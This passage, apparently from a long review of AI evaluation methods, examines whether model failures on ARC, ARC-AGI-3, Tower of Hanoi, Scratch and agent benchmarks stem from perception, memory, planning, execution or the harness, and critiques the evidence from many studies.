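The type of mistake depended on the input format. Gemini sometimes placed a dot one column off when it received the grid row by row, and placed dots one row off when it received the grid column by column. With images, it sometimes enlarged single cells into blocks, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the model cutting the image into patches that don't line up with the cells. Since the task involved no rule, poor rule-finding cannot explain these errors. The average scores are less reliable. The best text format averaged 86.0 and the next best 78.3, but two runs with the same image format scored 45 and −33 on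 one puzzle.

Wen and colleagues then had the model write instructions for solving a puzzle and apply them in a separate step. The median share of correct cells was about 0.69 when the model had three text formats and an image, and 0.42 with the image alone. This part used only one puzzle. Both steps used the same format, so the lower score could come from either one.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually*, by Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), varied the format of each step on its own. These are the percentages of ARC puzzles that the models solved:

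| Model | Text for both steps | Images to find the rule, text to apply it | Images for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Images helped the model slightly in finding the rule but hurt it a great deal in applying it. Zhang, Zang and colleagues explain that a picture makes the overall pattern easy to see but makes it hard to identify an exact cell, such as the one at row 5 and column 7. The large drop in the last column cannot be due to a worse rule, because the model applied the same rule in both cases. The small gain is harder to interpret, because the model saw the examples again as text while applying the rule and could have used them to repair a bad rule.

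This may explain why another study found that models state worse rules when they see puzzles as images. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 simple puzzles from ConceptARC and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. At medium reasoning effort and without tools, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of the puzzles in text form and 5.6% in image form. When it could write Python code, which it often used to analyze the image, it got the grid right for 75.6% in text form and 29.2% in image form. People who saw the puzzles as images scored 73%.

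Beger and colleagues then judged the rules by hand. In the image runs with Python, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

| Model | Intended rule | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |

A score based only on grids therefore understates how well the models find rules from images, though they were still much worse at this than at finding rules from text. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, a clear failure of perception that can ruin both steps.

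Text can also make a model look better than it is. About 27% of o3's correct grids in the text runs came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color code, and remove the first two. That rule fits the examples but relies on the numerical order of the color codes, which does not exist in the picture. The two formats therefore did not contain the same information, and some of the gap between them may come from shortcuts that only the text offers.

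### A parking puzzle in pictures and in numbers

In Rush Hour, a player moves cars forward and backward to let a red car out of a crowded parking lot. It is one of five tasks in *MentisOculi*, by Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026). They placed the cars at odd angles and off any grid, so that a model couldn't easily copy the picture into text. They also wrote a complete text version, which gives the size of the lot, the location of the exit, and each car's position, dimensions and direction of travel.

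Every model tested was at or below chance on the hardest puzzles when given pictures, but with the text version, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people did with the picture. The text doesn't specify which car blocks which, so the models had to calculate the collisions and plan the moves themselves. This is better evidence than the two-stage study that the models' reasoning was sufficient, because there was no describing model that could have done part of the reasoning for them. It rules out the explanation that they couldn't plan a solution to these puzzles at all.

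Comparing the text and picture versions does not show exactly what goes wrong with the picture. The text supplies coordinates that a model would otherwise have to measure, and turns the puzzle into a geometry problem. A model could see roughly where the cars are and still be unable to plan from what it sees. With pictures, GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens at its high reasoning setting as at its low one, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

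Zeller and colleagues also tested models that can draw pictures as they reason. These models often drew impossible states, such as ones with extra cars, so the researchers replaced their drawings with correct pictures of each step toward the solution. This helped greatly on a task about fitting shapes together, but the models still couldn't reliably beat chance on some of the other tasks, so bad drawing was not their only problem. They may have misread the correct pictures, or read them correctly and failed to act on them. Two models that reason only in text, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, benefited from the same pictures, so not all models that accept images have this problem.

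### Seen but not used

A model can report the right fact from an image and then fail to use it. In *MM-OPD*, Tong, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied small versions of Qwen3.5 on charts, mathematical diagrams and general questions about pictures. Replacing the image with a caption, or with the code that draws it, raised scores by 10.2 to 23.6 points. That gain could point to a perception problem, but in one of their examples the model had already written down the relevant values in the right order. It then started from a different, misleading value and reasoned correctly from there.

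To find out whether this was typical, Tong and colleagues took 600 questions and measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. Let C be the average attention from the answer to statements that support the correct answer, and X the average attention to misleading ones. Their measure is

F = log₂(C/X),

which is positive when the supporting statements get more weight. F was negative at every layer they measured when the model had the image, and positive at every layer when it had the caption or code.

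High attention to a statement doesn't prove that the statement determined the answer. Tong and colleagues also trained the model, given only the image, to imitate the predictions it would make if it also had the caption or code. Attention then shifted toward the supporting statements, and the smaller model's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 73.7 to 75.6. This fits their explanation, although the training could also have improved the model in other ways. Their questions did not include ARC puzzles, where the same failure may be more or less common.

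If a model reports a puzzle's grid correctly but solves the puzzle only when words replace the picture, Wang and colleagues' two methods would classify its error differently. Sorting errors by the first mistake would make it a reasoning error, because the model reported the grid correctly. Comparing scores with and without descriptions would make it a perception error, because it goes away when the model gets text instead. A gain from text is therefore weak evidence that the model misread the image. For stronger evidence, a tester has to check what the model reported about the image before it went wrong.

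### Newer models

The best models now solve nearly all ARC puzzles when the grids are given as text. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, from the organization behind the benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original ARC and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Claude Fable 5.2 and the best version of Gemini 4 are within about two points of it on both. Beger and colleagues point out that ARC evaluations nearly always use text, so these scores are strong evidence that current models can find and apply the rules, but not that they can read the grids as pictures.

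Outside ARC, the gap between text and images has persisted in newer models. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures, and accuracy fell by between 4.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 47.4% for a small older model. Making the input longer changed accuracy by no more than a point, which rules out length as the main cause. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) presented mathematics problems as images of the same text, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points. The paper also found a marked gap in Gemini 3.6 Flash, especially on harder science questions.

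Models no longer always do better with text than with figures. In *ChemArgus* (2026), models solved chemistry problems with either the original figures or descriptions written by the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two other models scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the figures, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. Models with similar gaps on whole problems could also differ on single steps. Qwen3.8-Max did 6.7 points better with descriptions on whole problems and 7.9 points better with them on single steps, as one would expect if it had trouble reading the figures. Claude Opus 5 did 7.7 points better with descriptions on whole problems but 3.2 points better with the figures on single steps. Apparently, it could read the figures well enough for single steps but had trouble using them over a longer chain of reasoning.

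## Case: reasoning or remembering in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the static ARC puzzles, consists of games whose rules the player has to discover. An agent receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colors as text, and makes one move at a time by pressing a key, undoing its last move or clicking a cell. It gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In the game cd82, for example, it has to work out how to turn a bucket and then dip it to reproduce a target picture. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones.

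The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person took h moves on a level and the agent took a moves, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that needs ten times as many moves as a person earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21, so a weakness that appears only in long games lowers the score a lot. At least two people solved each game on first sight, but the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

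### What the harness kept

The official harness is deliberately plain. It gives the model no tools, sends it the game history as text and prompts it for the next move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways this harness loses information. The harness discards the private reasoning that the model does before each visible reply, and it drops the oldest messages once the conversation passes 175,000 characters.

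A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell this limit leaves room for at most 42 grids. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a human baseline of 17,135 moves for the 25 public games, or about 685 per game. An agent that played as efficiently as a person would have lost access to most of the grids from an average game by the end.

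The model could still keep notes in its visible replies, which stayed in the history until they were too old. The original prompt mentioned that the harness would carry the whole reply forward but did not suggest writing notes. ARC Prize later rewrote the prompt to invite note-taking, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

### A diagnosis from replays

Before that change, ARC Prize went through 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures:

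- The models noticed what a move did but did not turn it into a rule. In cd82, Opus knew by step 4 that one key rotated the bucket and by step 6 that another dipped it, but it never combined the two.
- They took the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout.
- They won a level without learning why. Opus finished level 1 of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character, and this belief ruined its play on level 2.

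ARC Prize concluded that Opus committed to wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but failed to commit to it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the findings to a wider audience as faults in reasoning.

Forgetting could produce some of the same behavior. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect the game depends on, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. A player who had to work out the game again before every move might do the same. The failure in cd82 is harder to attribute to the dropped messages, because six grids fit easily within the limit, but lost reasoning could still have contributed.

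The GPT-5.5 traces are also imperfect evidence. The model did not return its reasoning in the standard runs, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that asked it to describe its thinking more explicitly.

### Keeping the reasoning

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI published a test of the forgetting explanation. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, replaces old context with a summary instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. (GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for this test.)

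The model and the games stayed the same, so something about the harness had held the score down. The fall in tokens fits OpenAI's explanation that the model had been working out the same game over and over. It also counts against the idea that the model hadn't thought enough, since it did better with less thinking per move.

The test doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI changed both at once. The context limit also changed, from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers this a small change because most of the text is grids, in which one character is about one token. OpenAI made the model, chose the settings and had an interest in a higher score, so a test by someone else would be stronger evidence.

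### Two official harnesses

ARC Prize left such features out because it wants to measure how well a model handles a new kind of problem, without crediting the model for the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. To see how much a tailored harness could distort the results, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one. In BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways.

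*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to new games and that the models aren't limited by their ability to read the grids. The TR87 result is good evidence that Opus could read the grids in that game, but it can't show that Opus could read them in BP35, where the harness made no difference.

Keeping a model's own reasoning is a much more general feature than a strategy for grid games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that were not developed for the benchmark and that every customer can use. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies offer different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

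ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the plain one, with the invitation to take notes. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score on the semi-private games of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Adapter. These scores come from different levels of reasoning effort:

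| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These results confirm, on unpublished games and with a tester that did not make the model, that the harness can greatly affect the score. In the top row, the score was 61.5 points higher with the Adapter, even though effort was set to "none". If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the Adapter had none to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses would have to explain the gain.

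Raising effort from low to max increased the Standard score by 45 points. Extra effort would also help an agent that loses its conclusions and has to reach them again, so this gain does not show that GPT-6 Astra lacked sufficient reasoning ability. With the Adapter, every score is so close to 100% that more effort could raise it only slightly.

GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness, scoring 62.7% against 7.8%. (TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the more popular comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses.) Some of Astra's improvement over Sol may come from better notes rather than better reasoning. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense, with a shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans.

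The gap has persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

### Separating summaries, notes and reasoning

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, took the difference between the two harnesses apart. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four configurations:

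| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarizing old turns closed 86% of the gap between the table's top and bottom rows without preserving any private reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes then led to a 27-point drop, and preserving the reasoning led to a 36-point gain. Notes and preserved reasoning may serve much the same purpose, since either can carry a conclusion to the next move. Lencevicius did not run a configuration with both, so we can't tell from the table whether preserved reasoning would help an agent that already takes good notes.

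The exact shares are uncertain because each average counts only one run per game. In the game FT09, two runs of the plain configuration scored 58.2 and 18.1. Two runs of the third configuration scored 71.4 and 18.1, and counting the higher one would raise that configuration's average from 36.3 to 49.7. Lencevicius also chose games with a large published gap. The evidence that summaries help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help, because the score rose in all four games.

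A separate experiment shows that losing context matters when the model can't recover the information it needs. GPT-6 Luna had to use a fact from an earlier turn that the harness had dropped. It succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 7.5% when it couldn't, which is about what guessing would produce. With the full history, it succeeded every time in both cases. ARC-AGI-3 is somewhere between the two cases, because an agent that has forgotten what a key does can often press it again, but every repeated experiment adds a move and lowers the score.

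If memory is the bottleneck, the Adapter should help most on later levels, when more of the history is gone. Published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash seem to fit:

| Levels cleared, of those reached | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 39 of 47 (83%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Level 4 and beyond | 15 of 26 (58%) | 63 of 75 (84%) |

The Adapter's lead grows from 11 percentage points on early levels to 26 on later ones. But the Adapter multiplies the odds of clearing a level by nearly the same factor on both, about 3.2 early and 3.9 late. The growth depends on the scale used to measure the lead, so it adds little to the case for memory.

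### Four nested agents

Agents that write code can do much better on these games, but they usually combine several ideas. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) wrote the rules of each game as a program, simplified the program, tested it against past moves and used it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.1% on the public games, but it is unclear from this result which of those steps helped.

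To find out, Rodionov built four agents, each of which added something to the one before. The simplest had to keep a written description of the game. The next also had to maintain a program that simulated it. Another received regular prompts to simplify that program. The last had to make its program reproduce every recorded grid exactly, and received tools for checking this. All four ran in Codex, with the same access to files and Python and one continuing conversation, so even the simplest could write short scripts. Their average scores on the public games were:

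| Model and effort | Written description | Program added | Simplification added | Checking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four rows. Simplification raised it in three, and checking raised it in all four, though by only 0.6 and 1.7 points at extra high effort. Each agent played each game once, and a single bad run can move a 25-game average by almost four points. For example, with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the checking agent scored 4.8 on a game that the simplification agent played perfectly.

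The design only partly separates the components of the original bundle. The last step added a fixed program layout, templates and checking tools together, and no agent had the checks without the simplification prompts. The design still shows that the program was not the main source of the success, because a stronger model with more effort and only a written description beat every version of a weaker model.

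Rodionov also ran updated versions of two of the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. At max effort, the one with only a written description finished all 183 public levels and scored 96.0. The same model scored 38.3% on the same games in OpenAI's harness, which preserved its reasoning and summarized its context. The model may have seen the public games in training, but that applies to both tests. Memory was therefore not the only thing missing from the official harness. Rodionov's agent also had files, Python and a prompt to build a model of the game, and either the tools or the prompt could explain much of the remaining difference.

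### What remains of the reasoning diagnosis

It is fair to say that poor memory held GPT-5.6 Sol back in the official harness, but the fault was at least partly in the harness, the software around the model, which deleted results the model had already worked out. The test provides much less evidence about how well the model could have remembered those results without help.

It also leaves open how many of the failures in ARC Prize's replays were faults in reasoning. Rodionov's results indicate that GPT-5.5 can probably do the reasoning that at least some of the games require. At extra high effort, the agent with only a written description finished every level of ar25, cd82 and ls20, the three games in which ARC Prize had described GPT-5.5 pursuing the wrong ideas. But better tools and prompts can improve an agent's reasoning as well as its memory, so this success doesn't show that forgetting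 caused the original failures.

ARC Prize could test this by repeating its replay analysis on GPT-5.5 with preserved reasoning and summaries, changing nothing else, and recounting each kind of failure. If the model stopped drifting from the mirror effect to Tetris and Pong, forgetting would be the likely cause of the drift. If it still played ls20 as Breakout with contrary evidence in its context, the problem would be how it used the information it remembered.

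## Case: planning or carrying out the plan

An agent can fail a long task because it has no workable plan, or because it makes a mistake while following a good one. In 2025, researchers argued over which problem explained models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

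The method is the same for any number of disks. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked several models to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning solved five-disk puzzles almost perfectly and began to fail at around eight disks, and its accuracy then dropped to near zero. The other models' accuracy collapsed too. Near that point, the models started to reason less, although they had used only part of their 64,000-token budget. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

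They also tested the role of planning by putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The collapse came at about the same point, so the models probably didn't fail because they lacked the method.

### How long the answer is

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test measured how much a model could write. Claude wrote much of this reply, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Its main arguments can still be checked. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the answers have these lengths:

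| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list at 99.7% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Under 0.001% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Under 0.001% |

A 13-disk answer doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, so any model would fail there. But accuracy collapsed with fewer disks, when the list of moves needed only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not the many wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found in the middle of lists.

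Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) add in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ. The last column of the table shows how a model with the same per-move accuracy on every puzzle can still seem to collapse between five and ten disks.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. The first error should then come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks, but Claude's often came at around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve. An error every 100 moves would also have spoiled about a quarter of the five-disk solutions, but almost all of them were correct. Claude's errors apparently became more frequent as the puzzle grew.

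### Whether a program poses the same task

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Four models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for a strong statistical test. Of the four models, Shojaee and colleagues had tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The program and the list have the same goal, but the model only has to state the method once to write the program, and the computer then applies it thousands of times. Writing the list requires the model to apply the method itself and keep track of every disk. The program is also no longer for 15 disks than for three, so success at 15 doesn't show that the model can handle a harder problem.

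The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may be able to recall it without working anything out. A tester could make this harder by starting with the disks scattered over the three pegs, because the usual program doesn't solve that version without changes.

The difference between the two formats helps diagnose the failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the method down but still failed with the method in front of it. These results are fair evidence that it knew a plan for this puzzle but couldn't carry it out by hand. They show little about its ability to plan when the solution is unfamiliar.

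Khan and colleagues' own experiment is harder to interpret. They used a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini solved only trivial cases and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five actor-agent pairs.

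Khan and colleagues conclude that the models had lacked a way to act, not the ability to reason. But the programs typically searched through possible moves until they found a solution, so Python did the planning as well as the execution. With 20 pairs, where such a search takes too long, GPT-4o used Python to carry out a bad plan and submitted an invalid answer. o4-mini noticed in a simulation that its first plan failed, and found a better one. The two models had the same tool, so their results must differ for another reason, such as how they plan or check their work.

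### A few moves at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the length of the answer was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with ten trials for each puzzle size. Each request started from the arrangement left by the previous moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks on. The output limit therefore can't be the whole explanation, although errors could still accumulate, because one bad move in any request could spoil the solution.

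In another test, two copies of the model took turns. The pair did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without progress. Each copy had to infer the current arrangement from the other's latest moves, so this version added a demand on the models' memory.

The follow-up supported the critics on River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had counted them as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for this puzzle.

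In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) further reduced the work models had to do in the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new arrangement. The models could also see all their earlier moves. Their performance collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once, and they often got stuck in loops.

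Neither the length of the answer nor losing track of the disks explains this. Accumulated errors are also a weaker explanation, because a player can undo a bad move. The remaining explanation is difficulty choosing a useful move from the current arrangement, and making that choice is itself a kind of planning. Su and colleagues suggest that the models may have done better on whole lists of moves because they remembered solutions from training. Each setting ran only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

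Giving the model a simple rule could help separate the remaining explanations. The rule is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg around in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Following it doesn't require looking ahead. If the model then solved large puzzles one move at a time, its earlier trouble probably lay in choosing the moves. If it still went in loops, it would have trouble following even a simple rule for long.

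### Dragging blocks in Scratch

Scratch is a programming language for children in which the user builds programs by snapping colored blocks together. In *See, Plan, Snap*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether agents can build a program that they can design. Their benchmark, ScratchWorld, has 83 tasks, such as making a balloon game or repairing the paddle in a game of Pong. A script runs each finished program to check whether it works.

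In composite mode, the agent reads the program as text and uses commands such as "add block" and "connect blocks". In primitive mode, it receives a screenshot with a list of the elements on the screen, and has to click, type and drag.

| Agent | Composite commands | Clicking and dragging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.65% | 13.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.29% | 6.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.31% | 8.43% |
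| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AWM | 63.86% | 14.46% |

AWM is a framework that saves successful procedures for later tasks. The researchers' headline comparison is between the best score in each mode, 78.31% and 14.46%, but only the second score used AWM. Claude's gap between the modes is 69.9 points when neither uses AWM and 49.4 points when both do.

The composite scores show that the agents could design most of the programs, so poor program logic can't explain most of the failures in primitive mode. But dragging may not account for the whole gap between the modes, because composite mode also replaced the screenshot with text. Many comparisons of screens with commands similarly change both the agent's input and its actions.

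The researchers therefore tested the two demands separately. In 60 tasks that each needed one drag, GPT-5 succeeded on its first try 23.3% of the time. Telling it where to start the drag raised this only to 26.7%, so most of the trouble was in deciding where to drop the block. GPT-5 correctly answered 90.5% of 200 questions about screenshots, such as whether two blocks were connected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perception is not the bottleneck.

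That is a little overstated, because the questions didn't ask exactly where a block would snap into position. An agent could see that two blocks are connected and still misjudge a location by 30 pixels. Not knowing how Scratch works also contributed to the failures. When the prompt included rules about where to grab and drop blocks, GPT-5's success on the first try rose to 31.7%.

Multiplying the single-drag score underestimates success on whole tasks. The tasks change about nine blocks on average, and at a 23.3% success rate per drag, nine drags in a row would all succeed about twice in a million attempts, yet GPT-5 completed 13.25% of the tasks. Some tasks needed few drags, an agent can try again after missing, and the list of elements may have helped. GPT-5 did best on repairing existing programs, at 40%, and completed none of the tasks that involved extending a program or building one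 to do a calculation.

### Plans that agents declare and then abandon

In Scratch, the researchers inferred good planning from success with commands. A more direct approach is to have an agent write down its plan and compare it with what the agent does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* Each model wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it worked in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result.

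A run counted as following its plan if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. On ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, 21% to 27% of runs followed their plans. The figure was 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified and 42% to 68% on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The models followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

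These figures are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the automatic check agreed with two human judges at 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges agreed with each other at only 0.35. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. An agent that planned to search three cabinets but finds the cup in the first has no reason to open the other two.

To find out whether abandoning plans hurts, Oota and colleagues built four programs, called executors, that impose a structure on the work. The predefined executor follows a fixed plan. The sequential one revises the remaining steps as it goes, and the hierarchical one divides the task into subgoals. The search executor tries several plans and has a judge pick the best result. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

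| Model | Plan in context only | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |

Oota and colleagues emphasize DeepSeek's rise from 48% to 92% and attribute the largest gains to execution. But the predefined executor, which comes closest to making an agent follow its plan without other help, raised DeepSeek's score by only 7.6 points and Qwen's by 1.0. Most of these two models' improvement must come from something else, such as replanning, subgoals or extra attempts. With three retries, DeepSeek's hierarchical executor reached 96.3%, higher than its search result. Gemma is different, because even the fixed plan raised its score by 36 points.

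Better plans don't seem to explain the gains either. A language model graded DeepSeek's plans, and those that stayed in the context averaged 2.84 out of 3, the same as those the sequential executor used, even though the executor's plans led to more success. But both averages are close to the maximum, so the grades may miss real differences between plans.

### Pencil puzzles with and without a checker

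Agents can also recover from bad steps if they find out about them in time. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested this with sudoku and 19 other kinds of logic puzzle, each with a single solution. In direct mode, the model gave all its moves in one answer. In iterative mode, it could make moves, start over, and ask a checker which rules it had broken. On the same puzzles, the success rates were:

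| Model | Direct | Iterative | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 20.2% | 56.0% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 28.6% | 33.3% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0% | 30.0% | 30 |

Without extended thinking, Claude had to give its direct answer almost at once but could reason between moves in iterative mode, so its 30-point gain may come from having more room to plan. This fits the much smaller gain with extended thinking, which already let it reason before answering. The checker and extra turns weren't enough by themselves, since GPT-5.2 with no reasoning solved none of the 30 puzzles it tried in iterative mode.

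GPT-5.2's large gain at the highest effort is also hard to assign to one cause. In the iterative mode, it could work in smaller steps, received feedback on its mistakes and had many more turns. In the full set of 300 direct puzzles, 35% of its requests failed before it returned an answer, which lowered its direct score. Many of its iterative runs also ended in such errors, so failed requests probably don't explain the whole gap. Waugh ran each puzzle only once in each mode.

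Working in steps helped on these puzzles but hurt on the Tower of Hanoi, possibly because the feedback differed. The pencil-puzzle checker could identify a particular mistake, such as two shaded cells that touch. The Hanoi tool blocked illegal moves but didn't indicate when a legal move led away from the solution. A tester could separate the effect of feedback from that of smaller steps by running the pencil puzzles with the checker switched off.

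### Newer models

Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both scored 0.3% on pencil puzzles when answering directly, but the iterative score rose from 3.3% for Opus 4.5 to 30.0% for Opus 4.6. The direct scores alone would not have shown this improvement.

The Hanoi results come from models released in 2025, and the best current models are much better at sustaining long sequences of actions. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 required efficient play over hundreds of moves, although the model needed a harness that preserved its earlier work.

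The Scratch gap has probably narrowed too, since GPT-5.4 did not have GPT-5 mini's trouble clicking by coordinates in the ComponentBench web tasks. But those tasks took far fewer actions than building a Scratch program, where one misplaced block can break the whole program.

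## Checking the diagnosis by changing the component itself

Suppose model A has trouble reading receipts on the screen. To find out whether the fault lies in the model or in a harness that shrinks each screenshot, the engineer can switch off the shrinking and run the same reports again. By contrast, Warrington and Shallice could change KF's tests, but they could not repair his injury or give a healthy person the same one.

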